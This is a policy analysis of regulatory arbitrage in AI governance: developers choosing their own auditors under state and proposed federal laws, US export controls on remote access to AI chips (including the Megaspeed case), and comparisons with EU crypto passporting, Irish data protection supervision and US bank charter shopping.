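The industry still wants one standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, told a panel on December 1 that conflicting state rules weigh most on small businesses, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, though very few of them can have concerned frontier models. Fiefia, on the same panel, wanted Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep subjects such as fraud and children's safety. He objected to even a three-year freeze, since "three years is a lifetime in AI". (Hodges and Cochrane had said the same about a decade.)

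Neither version of section 9 would stop a state from licensing data centers or from promising never to license them, because the clause concerns AI developers. A state license that required an operator to report safety incidents might still conflict with the July version if the operator also trained frontier models.

Section 8 of the July bill would also reach compute operators, by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with the developer. That last group could include a company that keeps hosting the model in its data center. The order would stay in force if the developer sold the business or moved the work to another operator's chips. Before 2010, bank supervisors could not count on their orders lasting this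 way.

### Choosing one's own auditor

A company that cannot choose its regulator may still be able to choose who checks its work. Two state laws from 2026 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act leave that choice to the developer.

| Measure | Must a developer use it? | Whom can the developer pick? | What does the checker judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yes, large developers, every year | Any competent outsider with no financial interest in the company | Whether the developer followed the Act, including its own published safety framework |
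| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | No | A verifier that the state has designated | The risks of an AI system, by methods the verifier proposes |
| FRONTIER Act bill, compliance audit | Yes, large developers, every year | Any competent outsider with no financial interest in the company | Whether the developer followed its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act bill, verification | Yes, the very largest developers, at least every six months | A verifier that the Commerce Department has licensed | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |

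Illinois and the federal bill both let a developer pay its auditor, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) applies the same rule to verifiers in California. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill that would also let companies pay evaluators directly on that condition, and would override state rules on the same three subjects as the July bill.

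The condition rules out the crudest kind of bribe, but auditors still face the same pressure as fee-funded bank supervisors did, because a developer can leave its auditor at the end of any year, and the auditor then loses that developer's fees.

The pressure could be stronger than it was at the OTS because there are so few customers. The federal bill defines a very large developer as a company that has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Suppose eight companies meet that test and four verifiers share them equally. Each client then supplies half of a verifier's income from this work, a far larger share than the OTS got from Washington Mutual. A large accounting firm with many other customers would depend less on any one developer. But Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do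 It?*, argue that the profession Illinois has called for does not yet exist, so some of the first auditors may well be small specialists.

Verifiers can also differ in how they test. Under both the California law and the federal bill, an applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the government decides whether to approve the applicant. A developer choosing among approved verifiers is therefore choosing among tests, much as a bank chooses among supervisors with different habits. Under the federal bill, verifiers would make a broad judgment about whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, and a developer would have good reason to find out beforehand which one was more likely to approve its model.

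The federal bill does more than the state laws to limit this:

- A verifier's report goes to the Commerce Department at the same moment as to the developer, so the developer cannot negotiate over the final text first.
- The department can order an extra assessment to check an earlier finding.
- It must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a suitable fix.
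- The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

A verifier that can lose its licence has something to fear besides losing a client. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, leaving only claims for death or serious injury through willful misconduct. Its verification section also has no rule for a developer that changes verifiers after a bad report. It does not require the old verifier to brief the new one, as bank supervisors should under the 2009 statement, or let the old one object, though the department could add such rules by regulation.

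Illinois has fewer protections. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a copy it has redacted and send one to the state. The auditor also judges the developer largely against a framework that the developer wrote. Because a developer can write itself an easy standard, it has less to gain from choosing a lenient auditor.

California's law began much closer to a private charter. In the March 2025 version, a company whose model held a certificate from a state-approved private body would have been immune from civil claims over harm the model caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show another early version, in which a certificate only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. In both versions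 the certificate would have helped a developer greatly in court, so developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

The law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 has neither provision and does not require anyone to hire a verifier. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. Removing the legal reward took away most of the reason to shop and most of the reason to seek verification. Some reward remains, because in a lawsuit over harm, a court may treat an audit that followed a state-identified standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A developer that expects to be sued could still want an audit, and would want a favorable one.

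## How can operators and their customers use foreign jurisdictions?

A licence from Illinois or Washington would bind only data centers inside the United States, but chips can serve a customer from almost anywhere with a good network connection. Operators and their customers can use foreign jurisdictions in three ways. An operator can build its data center in another country, whose officials then decide on its permits and any future licence. A customer can rent chips in a foreign data center over a network, which is called remote access. A firm can get a licence in one country that other countries agree to honour, which Europeans call passporting.

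Remote access has been used the longest in AI. Chinese companies used it to get computing power from chips that American law barred them from buying. Regulatory passports exist for crypto companies, and data protection law has something similar, but no country seems to offer one for AI data centers.

### Building the data center abroad

An American company that builds a data center in Malaysia avoids American zoning and air-quality rules but is still subject to American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, claims authority over advanced AI chips that depend on American technology, wherever they are made and even after they are installed in foreign-made servers. The US government therefore has some leverage over any foreign data center that runs on Nvidia or AMD chips, and could in principle use it to support a licensing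 scheme.

The US government has so far used its export controls mostly to decide who gets chips, and hardly at all to decide how operators run them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further by requiring a license to send advanced chips to any country, with officials weighing the security requirements that the recipient had agreed to, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up a finished model. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the controls on weights and a special authorization for foreign data centers (National Law Review, 2026).

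Moving computers abroad would not exempt a developer from the Illinois law, which applies to the model wherever the computers are. But an operator could avoid needing a licence for its facility by building in Brazil and serving American customers remotely. Training suits this well because nobody is waiting for an answer while it runs.

The United States does not license compute operators, so no American operator can have gone abroad to escape a licence. Companies that build abroad may want cheap power, quick permits or nearby customers, so their choices are weak evidence of how they would respond to a safety rule. Chinese companies, however, faced a strict American rule and responded by taking their computing work to other countries.

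### How Chinese companies came to rent chips in Southeast Asia

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. A year later, BIS closed a loophole that let Chinese companies buy the chips through foreign subsidiaries. Exporters now needed a licence to send the chips to a third country for any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS's regulation gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating outside China.

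BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power as a service was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider ships nothing to the customer. The 2023 rule covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, but did not expressly mention chips that such an entity rented from another owner.

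Demand for chips then fell in China and rose in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to a second National Law Review (2026) article, which attributes this largely to data centers built to serve China. Import figures are weak evidence of how much computing power Chinese companies rented, because they also include chips that smugglers moved on to China and chips for American cloud companies with customers in the region. But the trend was clear enough that both the Biden and Trump administrations treated rental as a gap in export controls.

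This was a simple form of regulatory arbitrage. The Chinese companies kept their nationality and headquarters but rented what they would otherwise have bought, and no one was enforcing a licence requirement for the rentals.

The Trump administration was meanwhile loosening the ban on purchases. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and a January rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how officials review such sales. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, so approved buyers still had a reason to rent.

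On May 31 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule had put this in doubt. The guidance covered chips supplied to those subsidiaries. BIS also told genuine data center operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they had (BIS 2026).

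### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and large Nvidia customer, shows how hard it is for officials to tell legal rental from illegal diversion. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while looking for diverted chips, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Investigators suspected that chips sold to Megaspeed had gone on to China, which would have been illegal whatever the law on renting. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal list of customers it would not sell to.

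The case then moved slowly. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times account that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

The Megaspeed case became a political scandal in late October 2026, when the Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese asset. The executive had close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China called the accusation groundless, and NPR said it could not verify it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had still not blacklisted the company. He also asked whether Nvidia had known its client and referred to sales to "pass-through shell companies", as quoted in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed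 cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, the first additions since October 2025. Suppliers need a licence to send American-controlled goods to listed companies, and officials will probably refuse it. Megaspeed denies breaking any law and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called Apex's listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted controlled chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. A listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime. The criminal investigation was still under way.

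Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, pointed out that Megaspeed's listing lacked an extra designation, called Footnote 4, which extends a listing to more goods made abroad. Because Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, he thought the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagreed, because a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips made abroad, and the listing means officials will presume that a licence should be refused. Tom's Hardware has the better argument for advanced chips, but McGuire's may apply to weaker ones.

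A listing applies to named companies, so a new operator with no history can replace a blacklisted one. The wider rule BIS issued a week earlier applies to any operator that sells enough computing power to covered customers.

### The remote access rule

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in mid-November 2026 as an interim final rule, which took effect on November 19, before the public could comment. According to BIS (2026), the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027.

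The main provision requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to some foreign data centers. It applies if the supplier knows that the chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States, because the rule depends on the customer's home country. Some press coverage, such as *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), instead described the rule as covering data centers located in embargoed countries.

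The ultimate parent test makes it much harder to shop for a charter the usual way, as Citibank did by moving its card business to South Dakota. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still counts as Chinese under the test, and so does a subsidiary of that subsidiary.

Even if a rule looks at a customer's ultimate parent, the owners can move that parent. Chinese owners might spin off a business, or place a new parent company in Singapore and keep control through shareholdings. BIS anticipated this, and expects data centers to check whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. It is less clear whether such ownership triggers the licence requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering companies that Chinese people or firms own or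 control, while most other law firms mention only headquarters and ultimate parents. A company with its headquarters in Singapore and a group of Chinese shareholders, none of them a parent, could be covered under the first reading but not the second.

The rule also covers access through an intermediary. According to Jones Day, a licence is needed when someone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for the restricted companies. Without this requirement, a Chinese company could pay a Malaysian firm to rent the chips, train the model and hand it over.

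The one exception is that a data center can provide any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system", the software that suggests products or videos to users, if the arrangement is reported to BIS. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content.

### What the threshold means in chips

BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The rule applies when aggregate TPP, the sum over a group of chips, exceeds 12 million.

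An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies have used for training, has a TPP of about 16,000. So 750 of them reach the threshold:

750 × 16,000 = 12,000,000

The rule applies only to more than 12 million, and the H100's exact figure is 15,832, so an operator would actually exceed the limit with the 758th chip. Newer chips get there sooner, as the National Law Review's calculations show:

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
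|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Only computing power that the restricted companies can use counts toward the threshold. A data center that rents Chinese companies 700 of its 10,000 H100s is under the threshold, while one that rents them 800 of its 1,000 is over it.

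An operator might try to stay under the limit by dividing the work among several sites. Suppose it rents 700 H100s in each of three data centers to the same Chinese customer. Each site provides 11.2 million, below the limit. But if the sites are "linked data centers", their capacity counts together, and the total of 33.6 million is almost three times the limit. Sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, and a digital connection is enough.

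Operators therefore have a reason to keep their sites separate. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises those with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. A customer could also get 2,100 chips by renting 700 from each of three unrelated operators, none of which would exceed the limit or necessarily know about the others. Working on one model across all three would be slower and more awkward, and if the customer connected them itself, BIS might argue that it had linked them. Running three separate projects would avoid these problems.

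On the 16-bit numbers common in training, the permitted 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year of nonstop running. Reaching the Illinois threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model would take more than four years, and longer in practice because chips never run at full speed for long. Three unlinked sites of 700 chips each would need about a year and a half. The TPP threshold would make it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips, but would leave plenty of capacity for training smaller models or running finished ones.

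The limit is also much stricter than the one in the Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 advanced chips, without a licence.

A data center below the threshold may still need a licence, because BIS now reads its 2023 rule to cover remote users as well. On that reading, a supplier sends chips "for" a Chinese company if that company rents more than half of the data center's computing power. The two tests catch different operators:

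- A data center with 100 H100s rents 60 to a Chinese company. It provides less than 1 million TPP, far below the threshold, but 60 percent of its capacity, so the 2023 rule applies.
- A data center with 2,000 H100s rents 800 to a Chinese company. That is only 40 percent of its capacity, but 12.8 million TPP, so the new rule applies.

### Duties that continue after the sale

Export controls have traditionally focused on the moment when goods leave the country, but this rule still applies to the chips after export. Suppose a company in Thailand bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve Thai customers, and in 2027 rents 900 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The chips don't move, but the subsidiary now has the use of 14.4 million TPP. The rule treats the new use as a transfer within Thailand, so the operator needs BIS's authorization, even if it bought the chips second-hand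 and never dealt with an American exporter.

Data centers that were already providing this much to restricted companies when the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to get a licence.

BIS cannot easily inspect a data center in Thailand, so it relies on the data center's suppliers. A supplier must collect information about how the data center checks its customers and be able to show this to BIS. If the data center refuses or cannot provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before going ahead. The supplier must also warn the buyer that a later change of use will require a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that suppliers may also have to check whether a permitted customer is training models for a restricted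 one.

This gives a chip seller, who profits from the sale, much of the work of deciding whether the sale is safe. The presumption gives the seller a reason to ask questions that would otherwise be bad for business. But it has far less reason to keep asking after the chips arrive, unless it hopes to sell more to the same operator. After the Megaspeed scandal, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are. That could expose smuggling, but it would not reveal rental, because rented chips stay where they are supposed to be.

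### Five more countries, and an exclusion for American firms

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. BIS will decide each application on its own facts, including how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials. That gives the five governments a reason to supervise their data centers more closely, because lax supervision will make it harder for local operators to get chips.

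Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much, to whom and where. So Google or Microsoft can equip a data center in Malaysia without asking permission, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The ultimate parent test now exempts some companies as well as restricting others, and a local operator could presumably gain the exemption by selling itself to an American company.

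The exclusion covers only the five-country requirement. As WilmerHale points out, the rule on remote access has no exception for data centers that American companies run. An American operator in Singapore can import 5,000 H100s without a licence, but it needs one before it rents more than about 750 of them to Chinese companies.

The rule sets no safety standards for the operator, which does not have to test the models that customers train, secure the building, protect model weights or report an accident. An American company could train the most powerful model in the world in Malaysia, and the rule would require only the monthly reports on its chips. The rule limits which companies get computing power, but a company from a trusted country can use as much as it likes for any purpose. A government that wanted safety conditions on American operators abroad would have to add them.

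The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country involves no export for BIS to license. Under this rule, a Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia could rent them in Virginia. Officials might prefer that, since American agencies can investigate an American data center far more easily, but any limit would have to come from other laws.

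### Does the Commerce Department have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Critics of the rule doubt that renting out computing power is any of these. BIS's own earlier advice supports them, because it said that a provider of computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

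BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it this power explicitly. The House passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority, prompted by what many saw as a gap. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and finds it unclear whether the existing one supports every part of the rule. An agency invites a lawsuit when it asks Congress for a power and then claims it already had it, although agencies sometimes ask for a law just to remove doubt.

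The rule is written as a limit on hardware rather than on a service, which helps BIS's case. Export law has long restricted what buyers may do with sensitive goods, and it counts a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so BIS can argue that it is only adding one more forbidden use. This argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips knowing that the buyer will rent them to Chinese companies. It is weaker when an operator bought its chips years ago without that condition and has since taken on a new customer.

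BIS also claimed that some of this rental was already illegal. It reads the 2023 rule as having required a licence to supply chips to any data center that worked mainly for a Chinese company, and it says companies that broke the rule should now report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice will presumably say they could not have known they were breaking the rule.

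The 90-day deadline for existing data centers is legally unclear. WilmerHale could not find which prohibition the new licence would lift, and the rule does not define the "significant" computing power that makes a licence necessary, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. The stated penalty for operating without a licence is "future export restrictions". That threat may work even if BIS's legal theory is wrong, because an operator that needs Nvidia's next chips has little to gain from beating BIS in court.

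Congress could settle most of this. In November, lawmakers tried to attach chip restrictions to the annual defense bill and circulated a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

### One crypto licence for the whole of Europe

The European Union has gone furthest in letting a firm choose which country licenses it and then operate in the others. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which began to apply to crypto exchanges and similar firms at the end of 2024, lets a firm licensed in one member state serve customers in all 27. The firm must have a registered office in the state that licenses it and do at least some of its business there. To serve other member states, it sends its home authority a list of them and can start within about two weeks, without their approval.

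This is close to the *Marquette* rule, except that all 27 countries apply the same regulation. A firm therefore cannot gain much by looking for a country with weaker written rules, but it can look for one that checks applications faster or less thoroughly. Malta has about half a million people, and its licence gives access to around 450 million, so nearly all the customers whom a careless decision might hurt would live elsewhere.

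Firms compare countries. Coinbase, an American exchange, announced in 2023 that Ireland would be its European base under the new regulation, but it took its licence in Luxembourg in June 2025 and praised the country's attitude to business. That praise, like Fifth Third's praise for a single federal examiner, does not show whether the company expected gentler treatment.

Malta issued some of the first licences, several of them to large exchanges, within weeks of the regulation taking effect. Other countries' authorities worried that it was moving too fast. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national authorities, reviewed how Malta had licensed one unnamed firm and published the results in July 2025. It found that the Maltese authority had enough staff and expertise but had granted the licence before resolving some material issues. ESMA thought the authority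 should have examined the application more thoroughly and recommended that it revisit those issues.

The finding resembles what the Treasury's auditors said about the OCC's acceptance of Vineyard and Silverton. It concerns one application, and Malta had a partial excuse, because it had supervised crypto firms under its own law since 2018 and already knew some of the applicants. ESMA did not claim that Malta had been lenient in order to attract firms. Still, the French, Italian and Austrian regulators thought the review serious enough to call in September 2025 for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. The head of the French regulator said that France might refuse to recognize a licence from another country. Malta's authority opposed handing supervision to ESMA, but the European Commission proposed it that December.

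The regulation lets a country protect its own residents from a firm licensed in another country. The country must first report its suspicions to the firm's home authority and to ESMA, and it can act itself only if the home authority's response is inadequate. The FDIC follows a similar order when it uses its back-up power over other bank supervisors.

### Ireland and data protection

European data protection law assigns a company a lead supervisor instead of licensing it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, the authority of the country where a company has its main European establishment leads any cross-border investigation. That country is Ireland for Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and several other large companies.

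Most of these companies had already come to Ireland for its low corporate tax, English-speaking workforce and access to the European market, not for its data regulator. Fees cannot explain any leniency by the Data Protection Commission, because the Irish government funds it. But the companies provide much of Ireland's corporate tax revenue and many well-paid jobs, so the government has an interest in keeping them. Local jobs may have encouraged leniency among American state bank examiners in a similar way.

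The law has a safeguard that American bank supervision lacks. The lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, makes a binding decision. The board has several times required Ireland to be stricter. In the WhatsApp case of 2021, Ireland proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and the final fine was €225 million. In 2023 Ireland wanted to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States but not to fine it, and the board's decision led to a fine of €1.2 billion.

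Those cases are good evidence that Ireland would have been more lenient on its own, at least about penalties, because the draft and the final decision concern the same company and conduct. They don't show why, and the Irish commission might just have read the law differently. With the board's corrections, it has imposed more in fines than any other authority in Europe.

The lead authority also depends on where a company actually makes its decisions. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million without waiting for Ireland, because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet have the power to decide how the company used the data in question. The same month, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data. From then on, Ireland led most cases against it.

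The other authorities can object to a lenient draft only after it is written. On the day the law took effect in May 2018, a privacy group complained about the legal basis for Facebook's and Instagram's personalized advertising. In October 2021, Ireland sent the other authorities a draft that accepted Meta's main legal argument. The board rejected that argument, and Meta was fined a total of €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaint.

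## How far does the banking evidence carry over to compute?

Charter shopping was easy partly because a bank could change supervisors without moving much. Countrywide, for example, kept its offices when it joined the OTS. If location determines who supervises an AI data center, the data center can't change supervisors while staying where it is. But its operator could still move the licence, the company that holds the licence, its next site or its customers' work, and most of those moves cost little.

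### What would it cost an operator to leave?

A large data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. A gigawatt is roughly Seattle's average power demand. About $30 billion of the cost is for computers, and the other $14 billion is for the building, land, labor, and power and cooling equipment.

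An operator leaving a state could take its computers with it, but it would have to spend most of the $14 billion again, less whatever it got for the old site. Leaving would have to save it more than $4.6 billion a year to repay that over three years. It would also need a new site with power. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months to build the shell of a data center and, citing the property firm JLL, an average wait of four years for power. The largest AI sites go faster, and Epoch AI found that they took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

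The other moves look very different:

| What moves | What the operator or customer has to do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| A running data center | Build another and move the computers | Up to $14 billion per gigawatt, and one to four years |
| The licence | File papers, if the law offers a choice of licensor | Legal fees |
| The owner's legal home | Reorganize or sell the company | Legal fees and perhaps taxes |
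| The next site | Pick another place before construction starts | Little, if the other place has power |
| Customers' work | Send it over a network to other chips | Little, if other chips are free |

Whether an operator can switch licences without moving its site depends on the law that creates the licence. If the site determines the supervisor, as it does for air permits, the operator cannot switch. If Congress let operators choose between state and federal licences, switching would cost about as little as a bank's charter conversion.

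Chips can change owners without moving, as xAI's chips in Memphis did when SpaceX bought the company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors may also own part of a data center through a joint venture or a company set up to hold that one asset, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will have joint owners. A rule that depends on the owner therefore has to define which owner counts.

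Where an operator builds next matters more in compute than in banking because so much of the compute industry is still unbuilt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for the most powerful single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. An operator that dislikes its supervisor can put its next building somewhere else. Plans can change even after construction begins, and Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's withdrawal from an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas.

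A bank can threaten to switch charters at any time, but an operator has the most leverage before it breaks ground and much less once it has spent billions on a site. It will presumably want written promises about its supervision before it builds, and a state that wants the project could make them long before any examiner visits.

Customers' work is the easiest thing to move. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, so distance hardly matters for most uses. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their chips, each from more than one operator. Such a developer could choose a lighter supervisor by sending more of its work to the operator under that supervisor, much as Minnesotans got Nebraska's interest rates by using a card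 from an Omaha bank.

### Fewer and larger firms

Banking is concentrated. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets are nearly 4 percent of insured institutions but earned about 86 percent of the industry's profits in the third quarter of 2026, according to Shah's *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady*. The four largest banks have at least $8.8 trillion in assets, based on rounded figures from the data vendor BankRegReports. That is a little over a third of the $25.3 trillion that the FDIC counted for the whole industry at the end of 2025. But the FDIC still counted 4,205 insured institutions, according to Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses*.

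Compute is about twice as concentrated as banking, and fewer firms hold the larger share. Epoch AI estimates from incomplete records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds around 25 percent of what chip makers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

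If a single agency licensed every operator and charged fees in proportion to computing power, Google would provide about a quarter of the agency's budget. Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 percent of the OTS's. If two agencies competed and each licensed half the industry, the one that supervised Google would get about half its income from Google. Charging large operators less per chip, as bank regulators charge large banks less per dollar of assets, would reduce these shares, but Google's would still be unusually large.

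A supervisory fee of $10 million a year would be about 0.02 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt site, whereas the small Nebraska bank that left the OCC saved more than 5 percent of its profit. No operator would change supervisors over a fee that small, but an agency that depended on such fees would still fear losing an operator.

Large operators also have influence through the spending and jobs they bring, which doesn't depend on fees. Epoch AI reports that spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. South Dakota rewrote its interest-rate law to gain 300 jobs. About 3,000 people were working on the Abilene site in July 2025, although many of them will leave when the building is finished.

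Having so few firms would also make leniency harder to detect. Agarwal and colleagues needed tens of thousands of examinations to measure the small gap between state and federal examiners. In late 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centers around the world, and the five biggest had 28 percent of their combined power capacity. No statistical test could find so small a gap among so few sites. (A supervisor with only a few firms to watch can at least watch each of them closely.)

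### Harder to measure, and no insurer to object

Bank supervisors can misjudge a bank, but its losses eventually reveal the mistake. Supervisors also have a common rating scale and a running count of weak banks, which Protos reports fell from 47 to 39 in the third quarter of 2026. AI regulators have no equally settled measures. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that the risks of the most advanced AI systems are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. They therefore recommend starting with broad principles under close oversight and adding specific rules over time.

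That may be sensible advice, but it would leave much to examiners' judgment, where leniency is hardest to see. Two agencies could adopt the same principle, that AI systems should be "safe and secure", and enforce it very differently.

Some of an operator's duties would be easier to check than others. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that operators verify their customers' identities and help governments enforce AI rules. They thought an operator could probably tell from billing and hardware records whether a customer was training a very large model, and how much computing power it had used. But the operator could not tell what data the customer had used, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without seeing its code and data. An audit might therefore catch a licensing agency that was lax about identity checks, but probably not one that accepted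 a weak safety test.

Banks also have the FDIC, which insures deposits and so can lose money when another agency supervises a bank badly. It did challenge the OTS over Washington Mutual, though late. No agency would have the same financial reason to challenge a compute supervisor unless Congress created one.

One advantage of having no insurer is that no common fund absorbs the losses. If thieves steal a customer's model from a badly run data center, the customer bears the loss and has a reason to choose a better operator next time. That doesn't help people who have no contract with the operator, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a customer runs on the operator's chips. They could live anywhere, so the state that issued the licence might suffer none of the harm.

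### What might hold operators in place

Operators depend on a few chip makers. Google designs the chips that provide about three quarters of its computing power, but the other four large operators rely mostly on Nvidia. A government that controlled the supply of chips could attach conditions to them, as the FDIC does to deposit insurance, and the American rule on remote access already works roughly like this abroad.

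This leverage has limits. An operator can keep using the chips it has, so a threat to stop deliveries works only if it wants more. Export law also does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. And Nvidia has little reason to discipline its customers voluntarily. Four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI, so losing one would cost it roughly a tenth of that total revenue on average.

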